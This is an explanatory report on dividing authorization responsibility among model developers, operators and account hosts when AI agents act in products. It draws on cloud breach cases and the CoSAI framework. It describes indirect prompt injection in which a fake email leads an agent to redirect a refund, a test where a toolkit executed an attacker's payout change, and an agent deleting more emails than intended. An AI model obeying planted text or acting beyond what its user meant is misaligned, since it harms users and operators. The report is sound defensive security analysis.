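# Who is responsible for authorization when an AI model acts inside another company's product

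## The companies involved, the parts of an agent, and the authorization boundary

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software on someone's behalf. Companies now build agents into ordinary products such as mail programs, shopping apps and customer-service desks. Often one company supplies the model, another makes the product, and a third hosts the account the agent acts on. Each time the agent tries to send a message, change a setting or spend money, something has to decide whether to allow it, a decision known in computer security as authorization. When several companies are involved, it is not obvious which of them should be responsible for that decision.

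Four parties are involved. The model developer trains and supplies the model. The platform operator (or operator) builds the model into a product, chooses which software functions the model may call, and runs the product for users. The account host is the service that holds the account, such as a mail provider, a shop or a bank. The user is the person who makes the request.

One company can hold several of these roles. When a travel firm pays to use OpenAI's model in its own product, OpenAI is only the model developer, but when someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is also the operator. Google trains Gemini, runs an assistant on it, and hosts the Gmail account that the assistant reads.

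Wrenfield Travel, a fictional company used here as an example, sells flights and hotels. Its app has an assistant that runs on a rented model and can change bookings, issue refunds and, if the customer has connected a mailbox, read the customer's mail. Wrenfield is the operator for all of these actions, but the account host depends on the action. The mail provider is the account host for mail, and Wrenfield is the account host for bookings, which are stored in its database. A refund involves two records, the booking at Wrenfield and the payment at a payment company.

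*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides these companies and components differently. Its layers are the human user, the operator or deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the endpoints that carry out the action. It orders them by the authority each holds over an action, so it makes sense that the model developer is left out, since a company that only supplies the model has no authority over a Wrenfield booking. But the scheme then has no place for the developer's duties.

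Sources in this field use the same terms differently. "Platform" can mean the operator's finished product, as in "platform operator", the cloud service underneath it, or the developer's service for renting models, which Anthropic calls the Claude Platform. In Microsoft's training page *Use the functions tool*, the "developer" in "developer-defined functions" is a programmer on the operator's side. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, mostly calls the operator the "deployer" and uses "operator" for whoever runs a remote tool.

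### Who controls each part of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the software around the model, and the tools are the services the model can use through the harness. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, a model without tools can read a hotel receipt but cannot file it.

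| Part | In Wrenfield's assistant | Who normally controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The rented language model | Model developer |
| Harness | Prompts, the code that passes on the model's requests, the loop that keeps it working | Operator |
| Tools | Mail search, booking changes, refunds | Operator chooses them; the account host decides what its own service accepts |
| Environment | Wrenfield's servers and whatever they can reach | Operator, usually on a cloud provider's machines |

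The right-hand column has exceptions. When the developer sells the finished product, it controls the harness too. On a personal laptop, the environment belongs to the user or to the user's employer. Users sometimes control part of the tool layer, as in Claude's own apps, where they can set each action to always allow, ask first or block.

Tools also differ in where they run. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the great majority of tool traffic goes to functions that the operator wrote and runs. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. An operator that enables one of these tools usually sees each call only after it has finished, and so cannot inspect it beforehand.

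Anthropic describes the harness in two slightly different ways. *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines it as the instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as an order never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. The NIST submission defines it as the wrapper that manages prompts, formats tool calls (structured requests by the model for software to do something) and runs the loop. Under either definition, a sentence in the prompt and a line of code that blocks a tool call can both count as part of the harness, but only the code still works when the model gets things wrong.

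In the same submission, Anthropic argues that the harness and the environment, rather than the model, determine what an agent can do once something fails. Anthropic sells models, so it benefits from this view, but the way agents work supports it. A model only produces output, and other software has to turn that output into an action. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their own systems in the same way.

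### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) frames these as two questions, "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?", and assigns both to a guard in front of each resource. The guard checks the source of a request and the requested operation against a rule that lists who may perform that operation. When a customer logs in to Wrenfield's app, Wrenfield can use her password to confirm who she is, but not to determine whether her ticket is refundable.

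The first question is harder to answer when a request passes through several machines. Lampson and colleagues wanted the guard to receive the whole path, so that a request would arrive as "Abadi working through a remote machine" and not simply as "Abadi". An agent adds another step to that path. If Wrenfield's refund service receives only the name "the assistant", it can identify the program that called but not the customer the program is acting for.

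Most of the design rules for such guards are half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight in the part titled *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, and four of them matter here:

- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority. A check at login, or when the operator first installs a tool, does not count as a check on what happens later.
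- Least privilege: every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. Wrenfield's assistant has to read airline notices, so it has no use for permission to send mail.
- Fail-safe defaults: the starting position is no access, and the rules list what to permit. A forgotten case then ends in a refusal, which somebody notices.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, an action needs two keys, which different people or organizations can hold.

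Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper opens with the example of an airline. A reservation agent, working at a terminal, may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the list of everyone on the flight. The computer enforces that limit. The same arrangement applies to software agents if the model takes the reservation agent's place. Surapani and colleagues similarly call language models "unreliable authorization subjects" and treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

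### One refund, from the sentence to the record

Ruth, a Wrenfield customer, types, "The airline cancelled my Lisbon flight. Can I have my money back?" OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes what happens next as a loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code, and returns the output. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Ruth's request takes two tool calls, one for the mail and one for the refund. An authorization check could happen at any of these steps.

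1. Ruth signs in and sends her sentence. Wrenfield can verify that she is Ruth.
2. The harness sends the model Wrenfield's instructions, Ruth's sentence and the list of tools. Wrenfield can leave the refund tool off the list, say for customers who have no paid booking.
3. The model outputs a call to search Ruth's mailbox. The harness can decline to run it. The mail provider can reject it if the access token, the credential that Ruth's connection created, does not cover reading.
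4. The harness adds the matching emails to the model's input. Wrenfield can filter them first, or mark them as outside material.
5. The model outputs a refund call with a booking number, an amount and a destination for the money. The developer may have trained the model to pause here if anything looks odd, and it can run separate software that screens inputs and outputs for attacks.
6. The harness receives the call, and no money has moved yet. Wrenfield's code can compare the call with the booking record. Is the booking Ruth's? Did the airline cancel the flight? Does the amount match what she paid, and is the destination the card she paid with?
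7. The app can show Ruth the details and wait for her to agree.
8. The refund service and the payment company receive the request. Each can apply limits of its own, such as a ceiling per transaction.
9. The booking record changes to "refunded" and the model writes Ruth a reply. A log can help Wrenfield find a bad refund from here on, but it is too late to prevent one.

The authorization boundary is where software outside the model decides whether this user may take the requested action on this resource now. For Wrenfield, the natural place for it is the step that compares the request with the booking record, because the earlier checks happen before anyone knows the amount or the destination, and the payment company does not know whether the flight took place.

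The authorization boundary depends on which calls an agent may make, as well as which tools it can see. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes choosing an agent's tools from deciding whether a particular call, with its particular values, may run. A format check cannot replace the second control, because an attacker's account number is as well-formed as anyone else's. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict the tools, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy. In a test on a mock merchant system, LangChain's default path carried out a scripted call that switched payouts to an attacker's account. Operators can add the missing check themselves.

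The research benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) simulates an airline that uses a model as its customer-service agent. The model's prompt contains the cancellation rules and a warning that the booking system doesn't enforce them: "The API does not check these for the agent". *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline policy, including the warning. The airline prompt in *τ²-Bench* (2025) also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer, but the model can skip this step because the requirement is only in the prompt. A company that copied this design into production would have no authorization boundary, because nothing outside the model would enforce the rules. These benchmarks test whether models follow rules, so they aren't evidence of how real airlines build their systems.

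OpenAI advises that if an application already knows which order a customer means, the refund function should have no field for an order number, and the code should supply it. This moves part of the authorization decision out of the model with almost no extra work. OpenAI offers this as a tip for reliability, but it is also a security measure, because the model cannot enter another customer's order number.

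### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Ruth's refund is vulnerable because strangers can write to her mailbox, and the harness puts what they write into the same input as her own request. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The threat to Wrenfield is the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the text in an email, a web page or a document without interacting with the system directly.

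In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection has no complete fix. The paper compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can eliminate that flaw because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and does not separate instructions from data. Training and filters make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anything will prevent it completely, and advises designers to concentrate on non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

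Suppose one of Ruth's emails is a fake airline notice with a line telling assistants to pay refunds into a certain account, and the model complies. The sender has no power over Wrenfield's money, but the assistant does and has used it on the sender's behalf. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had a licence to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

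Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not state which one it was using. Wrenfield's assistant is in the same position because it holds Ruth's authority over her mail and Wrenfield's authority over refunds. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. But a deputy can also misuse its authority without any injected text. Tymshare's user only typed a file name, and Ruth could simply ask for a refund on her neighbour's booking. She may get it if the assistant's credential covers every booking and no code compares her name with the one on the booking.

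Mellafe Zuvic holds that the boundary can stop this without information about why the model made the call, because the code refuses any destination that is not on the operator's approved list. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the same action can be legitimate or a breach depending on whose instruction led to it and what task it serves, so a defence that ignores this context cannot tell the two apart. They concede that perfect tools for tracing an action to the instruction that caused it may not exist.

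Mellafe Zuvic's simpler check is enough to stop the stolen refund, because the money is allowed to go only to Ruth's card. But the check would pass if the fake email led the model to cancel and refund a trip that Ruth still wants to take, since the booking and the card are hers and the amount is right. Tracing the instruction could catch this, but for now the practical substitute is to ask Ruth.

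Some failures involve no attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. The agent had permission for every deletion, so a permission check alone won't detect the mistake. Least privilege and a confirmation step can limit the damage.

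### Enforcing, repairing and paying

Hardy began by asking "Who is to blame?" for the loss of the billing file and then what to change, and he treated these as separate questions. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler its licence, but the first repair was made in the operating system. An agent that spans several companies raises three questions that also need to be kept separate, though people often ask only one.

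Each company's ability to enforce the boundary depends on what it sees and controls. Wrenfield has the booking record and the credential needed to move the money. The model developer may process the whole conversation, but it sees only the parts of Wrenfield's database that Wrenfield sends it. The mail provider can refuse to hand over mail, but it never learns that anyone asked for a refund.

The duty to repair a failure may fall to a different company. After the fake airline notice, the developer could train its next model to resist that sort of text, the mail provider could block the sender, and Wrenfield could add the missing comparison. Only the comparison would reliably block this way of reaching the stranger's account. Any duty to make these changes depends on what the companies have agreed, as when cloud providers and their customers write down lists of duties.

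Contracts and law determine who pays for the loss, and that can be Ruth or a company that had no means of stopping it. Surapani and colleagues say it is still unresolved whose evidence should be used to assign responsibility when a chain of agents working across companies causes harm. In Ruth's case, the mail provider has the fake notice, Wrenfield has the log of the refund call, and the developer may have the only record of whether its screening software flagged the text.

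## How cloud providers and their customers divide security

Cloud providers rent out computers and software over the internet. For more than a decade they have published lists of which security duties they take on and which they leave to the customer, a practice the industry calls shared responsibility. This is the nearest precedent for Wrenfield and its model developer, because in both cases one company runs a component and another builds a business on it. The customer in these lists is a company like Wrenfield, and the lists don't include that company's own users, such as Ruth, who books her flights through Wrenfield.

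### Rented machines, managed platforms and finished software

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical computer into many rented ones. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what they put there.

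The customer's share of the work depends on the service. A company that rents a virtual computer through AWS's EC2 service has to patch the operating system, manage its own applications and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. With S3, AWS's file storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer still chooses the encryption options and sets the permissions that determine who can read the files.

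Google Cloud describes three main levels of service. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides rented machines, storage and networks. Platform as a service (PaaS) provides a managed environment for running the customer's own programs, and software as a service (SaaS) provides a finished application such as Google Workspace. The provider does more of the work at each level, but the customer always does some of it.

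| Duty | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Identity and access settings | Customer | Shared | Customer |
| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer decides who gets access, even when the provider runs the operating system and the application. Microsoft says its cloud customers are always responsible for their data, the devices people connect from, accounts and access management. Customers keep control of access because the provider doesn't know what each person should see. Google can build a permission system for Wrenfield's staff, but it can't know whether a particular accountant should see passport scans.

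Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2015) illustrates what "shared" means in the table with the example of multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof besides the password. The customer decides whether to configure it, and Microsoft makes sure it works. AWS instead uses the word for jobs that both sides do, each for its own part. Amazon patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own systems, and each company trains its own employees.

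The three labels are a rough guide. Google puts its file storage under IaaS, while AWS classes S3 separately, as an "abstracted" service that leaves the customer fewer duties than IaaS does. To know its duties, a company has to read the list for each service it uses.

### Four conditions behind the division

The providers' documents mostly take for granted the conditions that make such a division workable:

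- Each side controls the part it answers for. Wrenfield can patch a rented machine because it has an administrator's access to it.
- The interface is specified. A request to a storage service names a file, an operation and a credential, and written rules determine the answer.
- The customer can see and test its settings. Wrenfield's engineers can list who may open a folder, then try to open it from an account that should fail. They will get the same result tomorrow unless somebody changes the settings.
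- Outsiders can audit the provider's controls. Wrenfield cannot inspect Amazon's data centers, so AWS supplies compliance documents that customers can use in their own evaluations. Google publishes a table of who does what under the security standard for payment cards.

Without these conditions, a company can be held responsible for something it can't change or check. Even when they are met, the company can still get its own part wrong. In the breaches of Capital One in 2019 and Snowflake's customers in 2024, attackers got in through settings that the customer was responsible for and could have changed.

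### Capital One, 2019

On March 22 and 23, 2019, an outsider stole data from Capital One, a US bank, about people who held or had applied for its credit cards. The bank discovered the theft that July, only after an outside security researcher reported the weakness on July 17. The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The stolen data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers.

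The bank rented its machines from AWS and had installed its own web application firewall, a program that screens traffic to a website. A configuration error let the attacker go through the firewall to make requests from inside the bank's systems, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Each AWS machine can reach a local metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials for whatever that machine has permission to do. Software elsewhere cannot reach the service directly, but a forged request appears to come from the machine itself. The firewall was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example, and the credentials the attacker obtained through it gave access to far more than a firewall needed.

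AWS blamed the bank. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden on August 13 that SSRF "was not the primary factor", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. He blamed the firewall error and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". This is correct under the published division, which makes the customer responsible for both.

The bank's regulator also held the customer responsible. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Capital One $80 million, citing its failure to set up effective risk assessment before it moved important systems to the cloud and its failure to correct the deficiencies promptly (OCC, 2020). The regulator also found that the bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses" in how the bank managed the cloud (Associated Press, *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge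 data breach*, 2020).

But the metadata service was Amazon's, and its design made the forged request more useful. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AWS, arguing that Google had required protection against this kind of attack since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS called their letter "baseless" and said the attacker could have used other methods after getting that far. This attacker may have had other methods, but that is a weak reason to leave this one available to future attackers.

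In November 2019, AWS announced a second version of the service, IMDSv2, in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. The new version required software to open a session with a PUT request, which misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on, and to attach the secret token it received to every later request. By AWS's own analysis, this would stop the vast majority of SSRF attacks on the service. In the same announcement, AWS described the old version as "fully secure". It left both versions on by default, so customers who did nothing got no protection from the new one.

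AWS changed the default slowly after that. According to its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), a new edition of Amazon's Linux used only the new version from March 2023, the quick-start route for launching machines followed in November 2023, and new types of machine were due to do so in mid-2024. In March 2024, AWS let customers make the new version the default for a whole account, one region at a time (AWS, 2024).

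Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found in its 2024 *State of Cloud Security* that 32% of its customers' EC2 machines enforced the new version of the Instance Metadata Service, almost five years after that version's release. Azure and Google Cloud enforced comparable protection by default. By the following year, half of the EC2 machines enforced the new version, though older machines still lagged, according to Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025). AWS now offers a stricter account-wide setting, but the setting does not affect existing machines that already allow the old version, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*.

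### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Snowflake runs cloud databases where other companies store their data. Starting in April 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to many of these databases, copied the contents and demanded money. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google Cloud, investigated with Snowflake, and they notified about 165 organizations that they might be exposed. CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks* named Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts among the reported victims.

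The attackers used passwords that malware had collected from other companies' computers, and Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of the passwords were several years old but still worked because the customers had not changed them. A password was enough to log in because the affected accounts did not have multi-factor authentication switched on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* lists this lack of multi-factor authentication first among the causes that Mandiant identified.

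The failed control was again the customer's responsibility. The case almost exactly matches Microsoft's 2015 example, in which the provider offers a working second factor and the customer decides whether to use it. But Snowflake had chosen the default, which required only a password unless the customer changed it. In June 2024, CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* quoted the company as "developing a plan to require" the second factor.

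Snowflake made multi-factor authentication the default for password logins in accounts created from October 2024, and announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. It later extended the schedule. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the multi-factor requirement for all users of its web interface between September 2025 and January 2026, and the last phase, which covers every user, between August and October 2026. The Portuguese version, *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*, adds that the company moved the final date from August to October after customers found the original schedule too complex to meet.

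### Who should answer for a predictable mistake

Before the senators' request to the trade commission, Wyden had raised the general objection in a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, which GeekWire reported. He argued that when several companies make similar configuration errors, the product itself may be unsafe and its maker may deserve part of the blame, even though attention naturally falls on the company when only one makes such an error.

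The objection is strong because the provider is often in a better position to notice a pattern of errors. AWS could learn from the experience of all its customers, while Capital One had only its own badly configured firewall. A published list of duties shows whose setting was wrong, but not which company could have prevented the error most easily. It also doesn't help the people whose data leaks, such as Capital One's applicants, who could not change the bank's firewall or Amazon's metadata service.

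AWS accepted some of this in practice. CIO Dive reported that Schmidt still blamed Capital One but promised customers new help, including scans of the public internet for their firewalls. Google went further and criticized the shared responsibility model. In its guidance, Google acknowledges that the model requires customers to understand every service they use in depth, and that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration. It also acknowledges that the division of responsibility is unclear when something goes wrong, since many incidents need the provider's help to investigate.

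Google's alternative is "shared fate", under which the provider helps the customer do its share of the security work. Google supplies ready-made configurations with its security recommendations already switched on, tools that look for excessive access, and a way to get cyber-insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. Dark Reading's *Why Shared Fate Is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* describes this as the provider stepping in where shared responsibility fails. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* similarly presents the compulsory second authentication factor as part of a "shared destiny model".

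Despite the name, nothing in Google's description of shared fate makes Google bear the loss if a customer loses its data. Customers still own their access policies and data, and Google describes the insurance as help with risks "that you must accept". The useful part of shared fate is the safer starting configuration.

The secure-by-default movement has the same aim. It asks suppliers to ship products in a safe state and make customers take a deliberate step to weaken them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs a related voluntary pledge, Secure by Design, which Snowflake signed in 2024. Secure by default is similar to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, but it makes the supplier responsible as well as whoever writes the access rules.

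Recent evidence from cloud AI services suggests that defaults matter a great deal. Microsoft's service comes with long-lived access keys already generated, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of the organizations using it leave that default unchanged. On Amazon's Bedrock service, only 17% of organizations use similar keys. The two figures measure slightly different things, since some of the keys on Microsoft's service may be unused, though even an unused key can be stolen. Both figures also come from Datadog's customers. Datadog also reports that autonomous agents now carry out intrusions lasting several days by combining exposed metadata, overbroad credentials and long-lived keys. Customers have less time to correct an unsafe default than they did in 2019.

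Providers have two decent arguments in their defense. Changing a default can break software that customers rely on, which is why AWS kept the old metadata service and part of the reason Snowflake's schedule slipped. Some settings also depend on facts only the customer has. Amazon, for example, could not have known which files Capital One's firewall needed. Neither argument justifies unsafe defaults for new customers, who have no old software to break. A reasonable division would make the provider responsible for the default, and the customer responsible for any changes it makes to that default and for permissions that depend on its business.

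### The same conditions with an AI agent

Wrenfield's arrangement with its model developer looks like a cloud service. The developer runs the model on its own machines or a cloud provider's, and Wrenfield sends requests and pays for the answers. Several organizations have therefore published AI versions of the cloud division of responsibility. But the four conditions hold for some parts of an agent and not others, and the dividing line is roughly between the model and everything else.

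The first difficulty is that neither Wrenfield nor the developer controls what the model does with Ruth's mail. Wrenfield controls the harness and the developer controls the training, but the model's actions depend on the training, Wrenfield's prompt, Ruth's sentence and whatever a stranger has written to her. Dave Vellante and Krista Case write in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

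The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that after a prompt injection attack, the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. All three can be right, because each contributes to the output. Microsoft's cloud guidance already makes customers responsible for mitigating prompt injection, but a customer who cannot retrain the model can do so only through the parts it controls.

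The interface condition holds at the tool call but not at the prompt. AWS could redesign its metadata service to refuse credentials to any request without a token, because the format of the request is fixed. Wrenfield can write "refund only cancelled flights" in its prompt, but no specification lists every sentence in an email that might lead the model to do something else. The refund call has fixed fields, and ordinary code can check each one.

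Testing has the same problem, because a model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. An engineer can test a file permission to find out what it will do next time, but can only estimate how often a model will fail. If a certain kind of malicious email succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for a thousand emails. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, Wrenfield would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to emails like the ones it tested, and an attacker can write another kind.

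Auditors can still check who has access to the developer's servers, whether the developer keeps customers' data apart and how it handles reports of weaknesses, much as they would at AWS. But they cannot certify that the model will refuse a malicious instruction, and Wrenfield, which normally has no access to the model's internals, cannot check for itself. CoSAI asks model providers to document known weaknesses, which would help Wrenfield decide what not to entrust to the model but would not give it a control to rely on.

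All four conditions therefore still hold for the credentials and for the code that checks a tool call. Wrenfield can give the refund tool a credential that covers only the signed-in customer's bookings, test it by asking for a neighbor's booking, and show the rule to an auditor. Capital One could have limited its loss in much the same way by giving the firewall permission to read fewer files, even without foreseeing the forged request.

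The argument about defaults also applies to the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined, which don't check a call's values by default. The operator is responsible for that check, just as Capital One was responsible for its permissions. But some operators will predictably forget it, and the toolkit makers could ship the toolkits so that a payment tool won't run without a policy.

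## Published schemes for dividing responsibility in AI systems

Microsoft has adapted its scheme for dividing responsibility in the cloud to cover AI. The scheme has three layers: the platform, which runs the model; the application, which is the product people use; and usage, which covers how they use it. As in the cloud, the customer's share of responsibility depends on the level of service it buys. Generally, whoever performs a task is responsible for securing it, though a provider may leave some controls for the customer to configure.

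Wrenfield builds its own assistant, so under this rule it has to secure the application layer. Microsoft recommends that this layer include a safety system that inspects the text going to the model and the traffic with plugins and data connectors. But Microsoft lists identity and access controls under the usage layer, with acceptable-use policies and user education. That suits a product that only answers questions, where access control mostly means deciding which employees may log in. With an agent, somebody also has to decide what the software may do once a customer has logged in, and Microsoft's three layers don't specify who.

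The Coalition for Secure AI's AI Shared Responsibility Framework expands Microsoft's model and similar three-layer schemes to five layers and goes into much more detail. The coalition's governing board approved the framework on May 26, 2026.

### CoSAI's layers, roles and central rule

CoSAI divides an AI system as follows:

- AI Business and Usage: the organization's decisions about where to use AI, and the regulations it has to follow.
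- AI Information: the data that the system uses, and who or what may reach it.
- AI Application: the product, including its tools and its connections to other software.
- AI Platform: the computers and services that run the model.
- AI Model Provider: the training of the model, tests of its weaknesses, and the documents that describe them.

CoSAI defines eight roles, which it calls personas. Four supply technology: the company that trains the model, the company that serves it, the company that provides the infrastructure, and the "agentic provider", which supplies frameworks or platforms for building agents. The other four are the application developer, the data provider, the people who use the system, and the people who govern it inside an organization. Wrenfield is both the application developer and the governing organization. Its model developer probably both trains and serves the model.

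The central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI's charts follow a common management convention in which the "responsible" party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. Vellante and Case draw the same distinction in SiliconANGLE and add that liability, meaning who bears the cost, is a third matter for contracts and law. CoSAI is less careful in its announcement, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), where it promises one "responsible" party for each component.

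### Who answers for access

No row in CoSAI's charts covers the authorization boundary by name. These are the closest, with one row on the model itself for comparison:

| Activity | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Agentic provider | Application developer | End user or organization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Supports | Supports | Accountable |
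| Plugins and data connections | Supports | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Integration security | Not involved | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Supports | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Supports | Not involved |

The check that compares Ruth's refund with her booking could count as access management, which makes the organization accountable, or as integration security, which makes the application developer accountable. Wrenfield is both the organization and the developer, so it is accountable either way. If Wrenfield had hired a contractor to build the assistant, the choice of row would determine which company was accountable for a missing check, and the two companies would need to settle that in their contract.

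The model provider is not involved in either activity. This result is convenient for the several model developers who helped write the framework, but it is also right for this check, which depends on Wrenfield's booking records.

The agentic provider's position is less clear. CoSAI's role descriptions give this provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution and the application developer a supporting part, but the table reverses the two. This matters for toolkits like LangChain, whose default path carried out the unauthorized payout change in Mellafe Zuvic's test. Under the role descriptions, the toolkit's maker should have supplied the missing check, while the table leaves it to the company that used the toolkit.

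CoSAI's notes on agents come close to a sensible answer. In them, the agentic provider builds a permission system, the application developer uses it to limit access, and the organization defines the business rules. For Ruth's refund, the toolkit would have to provide a place to check each call, and Wrenfield would have to supply the rule that money goes only to the card she paid with.

### How accountability moves with autonomy

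CoSAI also grades agents from L0 to L5, adapting a scale used for self-driving cars. As the person does less, accountability for the agent's behavior moves toward the companies that built it.

| Level | What the person does | Who is mainly accountable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, no automation | Does the task, with information from the AI | End user or organization |
| L1, human-initiated | Starts each step | End user or organization |
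| L2, human-approved | Approves a plan before the agent carries it out | Application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Watches the agent work within set limits | Application developer |
| L4, human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Reviews the results afterward | Application developer and agentic provider |

At the top two levels, the organization is still accountable for the agent's limits, the rules on when to call in a person, and its own ability to intervene. CoSAI advises organizations using L5 agents to have the agentic provider accept accountability in the contract for decisions that cross domains.

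Ruth's refund is at L2, because the app shows her the details and waits for her approval. Her click doesn't make her accountable for the agent's behavior. Wrenfield, as the developer, must provide a working approval step, which seems fair, since Ruth can judge only what the screen shows her. If Wrenfield let the assistant watch her mailbox and claim refunds overnight, the assistant would move to L4, and Wrenfield would share accountability with the supplier of its agent platform.

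CoSAI's scale is harder to defend as a guide to risk, because it measures supervision and does not account for what the agent can do. Its example of an L5 system is a research agent, but a research agent that only reads public web pages can do less damage than an L2 assistant that issues refunds.

A single product can also work at several levels. When Ruth asks the assistant to find an email, it is arguably working at L1, where the user is mainly accountable for everything the agent does. But she can't know in advance whether the search will turn up the fake airline notice. CoSAI asks organizations to classify each agent, but classifying each kind of action would fit Wrenfield's assistant better.

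CoSAI also expects more evidence at higher levels. Even at L0 and L1, organizations should document which tools the system may use. At L2 and L3, they should also show that the approval steps or guardrails work and run quarterly tests of the controls that let a person step in. At L4 and L5, they should regularly review permissions and test the kill switch every month or after each deployment.

### A chatbot that leaks personal data

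CoSAI's main worked example is an attack on a customer-service chatbot. A prompt injection gets past the chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal information from a database connected to it. CoSAI assigns each party a different part of the failure:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping one customer's processes apart from another's.
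- The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organization answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

This division is useful for deciding what to repair because it gives each company a specific job, but the jobs aren't equally effective. Training can't rule out prompt injection, so a model provider accountable for "susceptibility" can only reduce it and be honest about what remains. The application developer can stop this particular leak completely by giving the chatbot no access to other people's records.

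In an appendix to the example, CoSAI assigns responsibility for each kind of text that enters the model, depending on how the company buys its AI. Wrenfield builds on a managed platform, so as the platform's customer it is responsible for what the user types and for the standing instructions to the model. The agentic provider is responsible for the prompts that handle planning and tool calls, and the model provider is responsible for built-in safety prompts.

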